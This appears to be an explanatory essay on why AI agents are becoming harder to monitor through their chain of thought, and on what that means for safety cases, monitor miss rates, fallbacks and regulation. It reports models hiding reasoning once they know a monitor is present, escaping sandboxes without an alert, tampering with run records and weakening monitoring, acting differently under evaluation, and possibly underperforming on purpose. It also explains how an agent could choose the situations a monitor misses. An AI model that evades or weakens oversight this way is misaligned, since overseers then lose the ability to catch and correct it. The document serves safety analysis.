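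The 10 per cent figure also depends on Argon having written revealing things where a monitor could read them. A reasoning-only monitor missed between 50 and 83 per cent of Astra's misbehaviour once the model knew about the monitor. If the second monitor had missed that share of what got past the first in Argon's runs, between 39 and 64 per cent of those runs would have escaped both. This calculation mixes two models and two tests, so it isn't a forecast for either, but it shows how much the second monitor's benefit could shrink when an agent stops revealing its reasoning.

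OpenAI's result for Astra is more encouraging about combined monitoring. In the test where the reasoning-only monitor's recall collapsed, a full-trajectory monitor's recall reportedly stayed at 100 per cent. Unlike two separate monitors, a full-trajectory monitor can catch a mismatch between what the agent wrote and what it did, even when neither looks wrong by itself. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor in production, and Korbak wrote that they still work reliably.

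The 100 per cent score is weak evidence against rare failures unless the test was large, since a monitor that misses 3 per cent of attempts has about a one in twenty chance of catching 100 out of 100. And because Astra's reasoning alone was no longer a reliable guide, much of the evidence must have come from its actions, so the result can't be assumed to hold for quiet underperformance, where the actions look normal. The model card is less reassuring over a wider set of tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes it as saying that Astra has "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. "Full-context" is OpenAI's name for full-trajectory monitoring.

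### After an incident

Investigators use much of the same evidence as monitors but have more time to read it. An agent's record of what it did is not always faithful, so an investigator with no other evidence may reconstruct the wrong events or miss the incident. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with their run records, although their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

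An investigator can check an agent's account against records that the agent doesn't produce. Taylor and colleagues mention traditional security and network monitoring, which operators run alongside AI monitors. Network logs could show that a file left the shop's systems even if the agent's record omits it. They wouldn't show why the agent sent the file, so the investigator would still depend largely on what the agent wrote at the time to explain that.

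## How weaker monitoring affects safety arguments

Before a developer trains a model further or lets people use it, somebody has to argue that doing so is safe enough. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power make this kind of argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context and that can withstand challenge. A safety case divides its conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can see what would have to be false for the conclusion to fail.

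A safety case argues that a system is safe in a particular context. A safety case for letting the online shop's agent repair discount codes on a test copy of the website would not cover the same agent on the live site, where it could reach customers' data. The developer also has to decide how much harm is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower standard, under which the developer has to show that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Losing the customer database would be unacceptable to the shop but wouldn't be a catastrophe in that sense.

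Clymer and colleagues discuss four kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that its system can't cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Monitoring is a control measure, and it appeals to developers who can't yet guarantee how their models will behave, because in principle it works even if the model is untrustworthy.

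### Monitoring in OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to training as well as release. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, and it is still working on a framework to codify them.

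Six weeks later, Pachocki and the OpenAI team called monitorability "a core pillar" of these safety cases. They predicted in the same publication that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought, so OpenAI expects one of the main supports of its safety argument to weaken as its models improve. The team also wrote that effective control of agents relies on *confidence* in their monitorability. A monitor that works well in practice adds little to a safety case if nobody can show how well it works.

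How much OpenAI relies on monitoring depends on the stage a model has reached. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes different safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. Once staff use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale. Monitoring probably matters most at the middle stage. Agents that help staff with real work need access to real code and systems, so the developer can't isolate them as it would in research.

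OpenAI also wants other developers to make arguments of this kind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it has suggested that the companies' first shared safety check should cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified what would count as passing.

### Six claims behind a monitoring argument

Suppose the shop wants its agent to work on the live site and bases its safety case on a monitor. It would need evidence for roughly six claims:

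1. If the agent attempts something harmful, there will be evidence of this in what the monitor can see.
2. The monitor will recognise the evidence and raise an alert.
3. The monitor covers every use of the agent that could do serious harm.
4. The monitor is itself trustworthy.
5. A person or an automatic safeguard will respond before the harm is done.
6. The agent and the monitor will behave in real use much as they did in tests.

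Harm can get through if any one of the claims is false. AISI's own conclusion is about what monitors can catch. The effect on a safety case has to be inferred from that, and it varies considerably from claim to claim.

AISI's results most weaken the claim that harmful attempts leave visible evidence. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and when they do write it out, they are better at omitting specified content if told to. A developer can no longer assume that a harmful plan will appear in the chain of thought. The claim still holds for actions that are plainly harmful in themselves and for plans that require long reasoning, where AISI says monitoring remains useful. The developer could therefore keep a narrower claim, such as that any attempt to copy customer data will show up in the agent's tool calls, but would need a separate argument for harms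 it doesn't cover, such as deliberately poor work.

The sandbox test is relevant to the claim that the monitor recognises the evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without an alert in nearly half of its attempts. The monitor may have overlooked something suspicious in the commands, or the commands may have looked the same as legitimate ones. A better monitor would fix only the first problem. AISI also found that the monitor caught almost all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions, which supports the claim for systems that are hard to break out of.

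AISI's tests don't show whether an operator's monitoring covers every relevant use. In a real organisation, someone might start an agent from a laptop outside the usual system, or an agent might start a second agent that nobody has connected to the monitor. An agent might also interfere with the monitoring. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to weaken monitoring of internal workloads. A developer therefore needs a list of where the monitor is running and evidence that the agent can't change what the monitor receives.

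It is hard to tell whether the monitor is trustworthy because, as AISI notes, operators typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If a developer doesn't trust the agent because nobody has solved alignment, it has the same reason to doubt a monitor built from a similar model. AISI's monitorability tests measured the agents and were not designed to find dishonest monitors, but its study of its own cyber incident gives some reason for concern. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that real targets were part of the test. A monitor built from such a model might accept the same excuse from an agent, though nobody has reported this happening. A developer could use an older model that it trusts more, but that model may not understand what the agent is doing.

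The response also has to come in time. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how leading AI companies review their internal agents' work afterwards, which is called offline monitoring. This can work for harm that builds up slowly. Finding out a week later may leave enough time to repeat a sabotaged safety experiment before anyone relies on it, but it's too late to stop an agent from stealing a database.

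OpenAI has a much faster mechanism for research workloads, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. But the 35 seconds start only at the instruction, so if a reviewer first spends ten minutes deciding whether an alert is serious, the agent can keep running for up to ten minutes and 35 seconds after the alert.

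AISI's results don't include response times, but they suggest that operators may get less warning. For example, if the shop's agent writes that it will copy the database after finishing the repair, the monitor can raise an alert while the agent is still editing code. If the agent doesn't write down the plan, the first evidence may be the copy command itself, and only a safeguard that checks commands before they run could stop it in time.

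Evaluation awareness mainly affects the claim that test results carry over to real use. In nearly every run of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, and AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when monitored. This affects the whole safety case because developers rely on tests to support most of the other claims.

### How a small miss rate adds up

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs an agent 1,000,000 times in a year, and the agent attempts something harmful once in every 100,000 runs, which makes 10 attempts. The number the company should expect its monitor to miss is

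expected undetected cases = runs × attempts per run × miss rate.

With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the company would have 0.1 undetected attempts a year on average, or one every ten years. With a miss rate of 20 per cent, it would have 2 a year. The chance that at least one of the year's 10 attempts goes undetected rises from about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99^10) to about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8^10). Developers have measured miss rates well above 20 per cent for some monitors that see only the actions or only the reasoning.

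Whether two cases a year is acceptable depends on what the agent has access to. The shop could tolerate two unnoticed faulty discount codes, but an AI company could not accept two undetected thefts of the files that make up its most capable model.

The example so far assumes that the monitor covers every run and that every alert leads to a timely response. If the monitor covers 95 per cent of the runs, catches 99 per cent of the attempts in them, and the company responds in time to 90 per cent of its alerts, the share of attempts it stops is

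0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85.

About 1.5 of the 10 attempts would then succeed, even though the monitor misses only 1 per cent of what it checks. Most of the remaining risk would come from gaps in coverage and slow responses, so a better monitor would barely help.

A developer could make up for a weaker monitor by making harmful attempts rarer. In the same example, if the monitor's miss rate rises from 1 to 20 per cent, attempts would have to become 20 times rarer, at one in every 2,000,000 runs, to return to 0.1 undetected cases a year. Better alignment might achieve this, but the company would have to show that attempts had become that rare.

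### Why tests may give the wrong numbers

A real developer has to estimate both the rate of harmful attempts and the rate at which the monitor misses them. Even with perfectly realistic tests, this takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of attempts, a developer would need to see it catch about 300 in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident that the agent attempts harm less than once in 100,000 runs, the developer would need to see about 300,000 runs without an attempt.

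If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the developer will underestimate how often it attempts harm. In the invented example, suppose the agent attempts harm in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs, but only one-tenth as often in tests. The company would face 100 attempts a year instead of the 10 it predicted from tests, and should expect 1 to go undetected with the better monitor or 20 with the worse one. More testing wouldn't correct the error, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in tests.

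The estimate could also be too high if a model attempts things in a test only because it believes no real person can get hurt. AISI's investigation of its own incident is a reason not to assume this.

Estimates of the miss rate have a similar problem. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that a reasoning-only monitor was present, the monitor's recall fell from 100 per cent to half or less. Anyone who had tested only without the warning would have concluded that the monitor missed nothing. In March, OpenAI had found a smaller effect in earlier models, which controlled their reasoning slightly better if told that someone was monitoring or evaluating them. It warned that if models became able to reshape or obscure their reasoning under monitoring, evaluations could overestimate how safe they were. Developers also have no real attacks to test on before deployment, and AISI's *Attack policy selection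 can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that a monitor's measured reliability depends heavily on how demanding the test is.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the agent's attempts are spread across situations regardless of how well the monitor works in them, but a model trying to avoid detection may choose when to act. For example, a monitor might catch every attempt in 99 per cent of situations and none in the other 1 per cent. Its average miss rate would be 1 per cent, so if the agent made 10 attempts at random, an average of 0.1 would go undetected. If the agent could recognise the unprotected situations and acted only in those, all 10 would go undetected. This is an extreme case, but it shows how an average from tests can mislead even when each test result is accurate.

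Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argued in May 2026 that evaluation awareness makes evaluations less valuable as evidence. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a possible test wouldn't solve the problem, because the model may have suspected a test in other runs without writing it down.

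High-stakes situations are especially hard to stage. A convincing copy of a national power grid's control systems would be very expensive to build. If a model encountered a setting that detailed, it might reasonably conclude it was real. Developers can get far more test data about small website repairs than about the situations where an undetected attempt would do the most harm.

### When the argument is that the model isn't capable enough

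A developer may not need most of this evidence if its model couldn't cause a catastrophe even when unmonitored. METR took a similar view in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. It agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards.

The argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities can be a good one for a particular model, but it stops holding as models improve. The evidence is largely that the model has failed difficult tasks. A developer has to repeat the tests for each new model, and once a model succeeds at the tasks that matter, further testing can't restore the argument. The developer then needs to show that the model is trustworthy or that its safeguards would work. If the developer relies on safeguards, the argument depends more on monitoring than before, at a time when models are becoming harder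 to monitor.

Extending the invented example shows how quickly the burden on the monitor could grow. The company has 10 harmful attempts a year and misses 20 per cent of them. If today's agent could turn one undetected attempt in a thousand into a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be

10 × 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year.

If a later agent could do so one time in ten, the number would rise to 0.2 a year. To bring it back to 0.002 by monitoring alone, the company would have to cut the miss rate a hundredfold, from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, because most of the protection had come from the earlier agent's limited capability.

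There is also evidence that limited capability and monitoring weaken together as protections. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected results on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Models could consistently do more without writing out their reasoning if they were built on base models (the product of the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) with lower perplexity. Pachocki and the OpenAI team also found that lower perplexity improves this ability. If developers make models more capable partly by lowering perplexity, the same work can both invalidate a safety argument based on limited capability and leave monitors with less reasoning to read.

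Perplexity is less closely linked to the ability to cause a catastrophe, which also depends on the model's later training, tools and access. Better models can also be better monitors, so some of the progress will help the developer. But a more capable monitor is mainly better at recognising evidence. It can't read reasoning that the agent never wrote down, although it may infer more from the agent's actions.

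An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited may depend on monitoring. A failed test is evidence of inability only if the model was trying to pass. OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming, and the chain of thought is one of the main places to look for signs of this. If the chain of thought becomes less reliable, failed tests become weaker evidence that a model can't do something dangerous. METR's conclusion could still be right, and a model that fails many varied tasks in ordinary use probably does lack the ability. But a developer can't treat limited capability as a safeguard completely separate from monitoring.

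### Relying on other safeguards

A safety case can still hold with a weaker monitor if it relies more on containment, restricted access or other evidence. OpenAI's research environments are an example. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The monitor is a backup for the isolation, so an undetected attempt can cause harm outside only if the isolation also fails.

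In the invented example, a sandbox that blocked 95 per cent of the attempts the monitor missed would reduce the 2 undetected attempts a year to 0.1 successful ones. The company would then be as well protected as it was with the better monitor and no sandbox. But if the attempts the monitor misses are the more skilful ones, the sandbox's success rate against all attempts will overstate its success rate against these.

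AISI also combined containment with monitoring when it responded to its own incident. AISI says it had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work to tighten security.

Containment limits what an agent can do by restricting what it can reach. A research team can test many abilities in a closed environment, but the shop can't have an agent maintain its live site without giving it access to the site. The shop could still withhold the customer database, or require a person to approve any command that touches it. The choice is harder for an AI company whose staff use agents throughout their work, because the access that makes an agent useful for improving the company's safety systems could also let it damage them.

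Restricting an agent's access doesn't help much when the harm lies in the work it was supposed to deliver, such as a safety experiment it secretly sabotaged. The developer has to check that work or find other grounds for trusting the agent.

Such grounds might come from the training process. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. It proposes that outside organisations examine the training run, including earlier versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, an examiner might find that an early version cheated openly and that later versions stopped mentioning it while the suspicious results continued, which a test of the final model alone could miss.

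Evidence like this could support an argument that the model is trustworthy, in which case the monitor would have fewer harmful attempts to catch. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments. They would still depend partly on monitorability, because the examiners would have less evidence if a model had learned during training to leave things out of its reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic. It argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan for chain-of-thought monitoring, and that within a year such monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it. It acknowledges that OpenAI is investing in other methods but doubts that they will succeed. Its objection is strongest for agents that need broad access and do work that is hard to check, because containment can't replace the missing evidence about what they are trying to do. A developer that can't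 make a convincing safety case for such a use without the monitor would have to reduce the agent's access until it can, or keep the agent out of that work.

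## What AISI asks developers to do

A developer can make up for a weak monitor by cutting an agent's access or keeping it out of a kind of work altogether, but then loses useful work the agent could have done. The developer could instead build models that are easier to monitor, or prepare other forms of oversight before it needs them. AISI asked for both in May, when *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor and colleagues) recommended that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, preserve "oversight affordances" by design, and invest in newer oversight techniques as fallbacks. Oversight affordances are features of a system that help people see what it is doing, such as reasoning written in plain language.

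AISI's recommendations are for the companies that build models. An online shop that uses an AI agent can decide which files the agent may open, but it has no say in how the developer trained the model.

AISI's May recommendations describe what developers could do to prevent the decline it forecast. The December measurements by Taylor and colleagues give developers more reason to act.

In December, AISI also described some common practices without recommending them. It says in the blog post that companies typically have one frontier agent monitor another, alongside traditional security or network monitoring. In the primer, AISI links the harm an agent could do to its access and the stakes of its work. An operator might infer from this that it should watch its most powerful agents most closely, but AISI does not make that recommendation there.

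### Tracking and reporting changes

To follow the first recommendation, a developer could measure properties such as no-CoT capability and CoT controllability in each new model and publish the results. This would reduce the risk that a developer keeps relying on a monitor after the properties it depends on have weakened, though it wouldn't make any model easier to monitor.

AISI tracks such properties in its pre-release tests, but developers can start earlier because they have access to a model throughout its training and to internal prototypes they may never release. AISI wrote in October that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. If a company first measures monitorability a week before release, its staff may already have been using the model as an agent for months.

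The tests should cost little compared with training a frontier model, but publishing the results can put a developer at a disadvantage. When OpenAI began rolling out Astra, The Stack opened its report with the company's warning that the model's reasoning was much harder to monitor. A company that published nothing would have avoided that coverage. Detailed results may also give rivals clues about how a company built its model.

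In December, draganover asked for a more specific disclosure. All frontier developers, the post argues, should publish how the perplexity of their base models relates to the no-CoT time horizons of the finished models, as OpenAI has already done. Perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in a text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If a model gave every token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options each time.

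The relationship is useful because a developer knows a base model's perplexity before the later stages of training are finished. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's last three base models had perplexities of 8, 7 and 6 on the same text, and the finished models had no-CoT horizons of 2, 6 and 18 minutes. If the horizon kept tripling, a base model with a perplexity of 5 would lead to a finished model with a horizon of about 54 minutes. The company, and anyone who had seen the published figures, would expect that model to be harder to monitor, although three points are a weak basis for a forecast.

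Two models with the same perplexity could also have quite different horizons if their architectures differ. According to draganover, changes to a model's design can raise its no-CoT ability further, and Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times before producing each token.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, has proposed tracking architecture directly by having companies report their models' opaque serial depth. This is roughly how many steps of computation a model can do one after another before it has to write something people can read. An ordinary model with 60 layers has a depth of about 60. Looping through the layers four times would raise it to about 240. If, instead of looping, the model could pass its full internal state from one token to the next for 1,000 tokens without writing anything readable, its depth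 could reach 60,000, because each token's computation would continue from where the last one finished. Experts disagree about whether models that pass their internal state along this way will become dominant.

Depth shows how much hidden reasoning a design allows, not how much useful reasoning the model does, so it would need to be used alongside behavioural tests such as AISI's. Depth has the advantage that a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test.

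Redwood Research also explains how outsiders could check such a report. Companies would work with independent evaluators, who would verify the rough distribution of depths across all models near the frontier. These include every general-purpose internal model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, even a pure research prototype. The evaluators wouldn't have to see the designs. Redwood Research thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the evaluator.

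This would protect trade secrets fairly well, since an evaluator could report that one prototype had far greater depth than the rest without describing how it worked. But the evaluator would depend on staff knowing the truth and being willing to tell it. In a large company, few people may know the details of an experimental model, and they are likely to be the ones working on it, so the reporting channel helps only if one of them is willing to use it.

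### Keeping reasoning readable by design

The second recommendation is meant to keep monitorability from declining. Its main idea goes back to the July 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. Bengio and colleagues argued that developers should consider how their development decisions affect this kind of monitorability, because it may be fragile. Joseph Bloom of AISI co-wrote that paper and both of the institute's 2026 reports. The paper's endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic.

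In the May report, AISI asks developers to *preserve* the features that oversight needs. This is firmer than the earlier request to *consider* how a decision affects monitorability, because a developer can consider the effect and go ahead anyway.

Astra shows how little the earlier wording required. When safety researchers were saying that the model reasoned less in visible text, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper. The 2025 paper also asked developers to report such changes, and OpenAI did report that Astra was harder to monitor. But a request to consider the effects of a decision did not prevent the company from building the model. OpenAI may have fully satisfied that request by weighing the loss carefully and deciding that the gain was worth it.

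Pachocki and the OpenAI team found that some changes to a model's architecture improve the reasoning it does without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase its control over what it writes. Developers who want to keep models monitorable could therefore reject an architecture, change how they reward a model, or filter its training data.

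The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to work on safety, makes a similar recommendation in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The brief calls the chain of thought a fragile window into a model's reasoning and recommends investing in research on how well people can monitor it. It is more explicit than the 2025 abstract about how developers could preserve that window. It suggests they might decline a change to an algorithm that would make a model slightly more capable if it also made the chain of thought much less legible.

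The choice in that example looks easy because the gain is small and the loss is large. The example gives less guidance when both are large. The Forum's example clearly covers a change that makes an agent fix 2 per cent more faults in the shop's website but turns half of its reasoning into unreadable shorthand. If the same change fixed 40 per cent more faults, a developer would have to decide whether the gain justified the loss of monitorability, and the example's words "slightly" and "much" would not settle that.

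The Forum also says that its advice is "simply one consideration among many" and that other considerations may override it. Its example is process supervision, in which developers reward a model for good steps in its reasoning as well as for the right answer. This may make models safer, but it may also require developers to train the chain of thought directly. The model could then learn to write steps that look good to the scorer, which would make its chain of thought less reliable for monitoring. The Forum accepts that future research may support using process supervision even if it makes models harder to monitor.

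This exception is sensible, since monitorability is a means to safety and another method might improve safety more. But it makes the recommendation hard to enforce, because a developer can nearly always name some other consideration. Outsiders could judge a developer more easily if it recorded which changes it accepted or rejected and how it expected each to affect monitoring. Without such a record, they can't tell whether a company turned down a useful change or never thought of it.

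Developers can sometimes make AI easier to monitor without losing capability. OpenAI's researchers found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall. For example, using invented prices, suppose the larger model needs 1,000 tokens for a task at 10 pence per thousand, and the smaller one needs 6,000 tokens at 2.5 pence per thousand. The task costs 10 pence with the larger model and 15 pence with the smaller one. Over a million tasks, the developer would pay an extra £50,000 for reasoning that a monitor can read. A company can sometimes limit this extra spending to tasks where the stakes justify it. The shop might use the larger model to write product descriptions and the smaller one to work on its payment system.

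Customers would also notice the difference in speed, because six times as many tokens will usually take longer to produce, even if the smaller model generates each one faster. A programmer waiting for a repair may switch to a rival's agent.

### Preparing fallbacks

Third, because the first two recommendations may not be enough, Taylor and colleagues want developers to invest in emerging techniques as fallbacks "against continued degradation of current methods". Developers now rely mainly on a model's behaviour and its chain of thought, so the obvious places to look are the other sources of evidence in the May report: internal states, memory design and honesty training. Most of the training methods are at an early stage, but many of the experts interviewed for the report thought that with enough effort they could become central to oversight.

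Timing is the main difficulty. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI and had also worked on the 2025 paper, wrote in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now". A developer that waits until its monitors fail would have to choose between running agents without adequate oversight and withdrawing them from work that its staff and customers depend on. If it starts earlier, while its monitors still seem to work, it has to pay for research that may produce nothing useful.

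Even a method that works can be expensive to run. OpenAI has added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, with a system that parallels its internal one, and says this came with "significant compute cost". It also describes alignment as its primary means of preventing misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer of protection. A developer would have to run a fallback alongside its existing system for a while to learn whether the fallback was good enough to take over, and running both would add to the compute cost.

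A research budget would be evidence of a developer's investment, but not of a working fallback. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose a more demanding check, in which independent evaluators work inside a company and test specific claims about its monitoring. These include that monitors are running in every internal setting, that the monitors are trusted, and that they would detect a rogue internal deployment (roughly, an agent running inside the company but outside its control). The proposal focuses on whether anyone would notice an agent that subverted a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately, and it deliberately leaves out containment.

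The same kind of access could show whether a fallback is ready. An evaluator could stage a series of harmful attempts and count how many the monitoring system catches with and without the agent's chain of thought. Suppose it catches 95 out of 100 with the chain of thought and 60 without it. The company would then know that 35 of those catches depend on written reasoning, and could test whether a new technique recovers them. As with any staged test, the result might not carry over to real use.

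### From recommendations to possible standards

On 22 September, the UK's prime minister told the United Nations General Assembly that the country would work towards principles and standards to ensure that developers build the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, in which it said it would play a key role in this work. It argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and set out the practices and controls it considered most urgent.

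The October paper is broader than the May report, which deals only with oversight. Daws (2026) describes the October paper in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. In May, AISI asked developers to act, but in October it proposed to develop best practice with them and other technical authorities, drawing on its three years of experience testing models. It said the results could later inform formal technical standards.

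None of this is binding, because AISI said in the same paper that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. Each developer still decides whether to follow the May recommendations at all, and if so, which properties to measure, what to publish, how much capability to give up for legible reasoning, and when a fallback is good enough. AISI can put some pressure on companies by publishing what it finds when it tests their models, but it depends on those companies for access.

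Formal standards would narrow these choices even if they were voluntary. A hospital buying an AI agent now has no agreed way to ask whether people can monitor it. With a standard, the hospital could require compliance in its contract, and the developer would have to show that it complied or lose the sale. For this to work, the standard would need requirements that are easy to check, such as publishing the results of a named test for every model, rather than ones as vague as "preserve oversight by design."

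American politicians are considering much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor or licensing body could ask about monitorability, but neither guarantees that anyone will set a minimum level for it.

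### The cost of acting alone

A developer that gives up capability to keep its models monitorable may lose customers to one that doesn't. If enough customers leave, the developer will have less money for safety research and less influence over the industry, and the most widely used models will be the less monitorable ones anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members compete with one another, accepts that commercial as well as technical pressures could leave developers unable to monitor models' reasoning.

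A simple game illustrates the problem. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a change that makes models more capable but harder to monitor. The invented scores below combine each developer's commercial position with its share of the harm from weaker oversight across the industry. A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B rejects the change | B adopts the change |
|---|---|---|
| A rejects the change | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
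| A adopts the change | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Developers A and B would both be better off if neither adopted the change (3 points each) than if both did (2 points each). But each gains a point by adopting it, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Asking them to *consider* monitorability wouldn't alter the result, because they could consider it fully and still have the same reason to adopt the change.

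One reply is that monitorability also benefits the developer that keeps it. AI companies are heavy users of their own agents, and they would be among the first victims of one that sabotaged their research or stole their models. Korbak's remark that there is no good substitute for monitorability suggests that this benefit could be large. If rejecting the change adds v points to a developer's score, and v is greater than 1, each developer does better by rejecting it, whatever the other does.

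This reply works if companies estimate v correctly, but they may well underestimate it. The lost sales would show up within months, while the benefit is a lower chance of a serious incident that may never happen. Some of the harm from an incident would also fall on people outside the company, so it wouldn't appear in the company's accounts.

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Winter (2026) argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that capability gains must not come at the expense of the public's ability to scrutinise these systems. This argument is better understood as a reason not to leave the decision to individual companies, because it doesn't reduce the disadvantage to the company that shows restraint first.

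A rule that applied to every developer could remove the disadvantage, provided that the average penalty for breaking it was greater than the gain. In the game, a company gains one point by adopting the change. If the penalty is F and the chance of detection is q, the rule works only if q × F is greater than 1. A penalty of 5 points with a 10 per cent chance of detection averages half a point, so a company would still gain by cheating. With a 50 per cent chance, the average penalty is 2.5 points, which is more than the company gains. Independent checks such as those Redwood Research proposes are therefore important for more than transparency, because a company has little reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

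OpenAI's proposed shared safety check could develop into such a rule if the companies agreed on what counts as passing. AISI's best practice carries no penalty for companies that ignore it, but they might still follow it to protect their reputations, or because they expect it to become a standard and want to avoid redesigning their models later. A British or American rule might not apply to developers in other countries, so companies that followed it could still fall behind competitors there.

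The competitive objection is harder to answer when monitorability declines because of general progress. The Frontier Model Forum has in mind a developer that turns down one optional change to keep its model's reasoning legible. A company could refuse to build a looped transformer, or to put training pressure on the chain of thought, and still compete. But Pachocki and the OpenAI team found that models also get better at unwritten reasoning as the perplexity of their base models falls, and lowering perplexity is one of the main ways developers make models better at almost everything. A company could hardly stop improving its base models and remain competitive. For that part of the decline, AISI's recommendation to preserve oversight by design gives a developer little it could do alone without falling behind, and much more depends on whether the fallbacks are ready in time.

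## Whether monitorability can be kept or restored

AISI's researchers see no sign that the trends they measured will reverse on their own, according to 凤凰网科技. Developers might still be able to reverse them. In May, Taylor wrote that there were promising ways to preserve existing oversight for longer. How well these could work depends on why models are becoming harder to monitor.

### What is driving the decline

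OpenAI investigated the causes in a study it published on 10 November 2026. Pachocki and colleagues examined how four parts of a model's development affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, the two proxies for monitorability that AISI also measures. The four parts are pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and the use of data written by other models.

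Models reasoned better without writing out their steps when their base models predicted text more accurately (had lower perplexity). Some architectural changes also improved this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains.

As a base model's perplexity falls, meaning it predicts text better, it will tend to get better at reasoning it doesn't write down, because ordinary text is full of answers without their working. For example, a web page might say that a £35 jacket with 20 per cent off costs £28. To predict the "28", the model has to do the arithmetic within the computation for that token, because the page doesn't show the working.

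Monitorability depends partly on a system's architecture. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier AI systems, a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text. Designs such as looped models weaken that requirement.

The finding about reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with earlier evidence. In March, OpenAI reported that larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, but that control fell quickly with more post-training, the stages after pretraining. This suggests that further training should have helped monitors. Both findings could be right, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what developers reward. A model rewarded only for correct answers gets little practice at steering its reasoning, while one rewarded for following detailed instructions might also get better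 at following instructions about its reasoning. This explanation is a guess, but the March study doesn't rule it out. According to the technology site The Decoder, the study didn't explore whether fine-tuning or targeted reinforcement learning could raise control.

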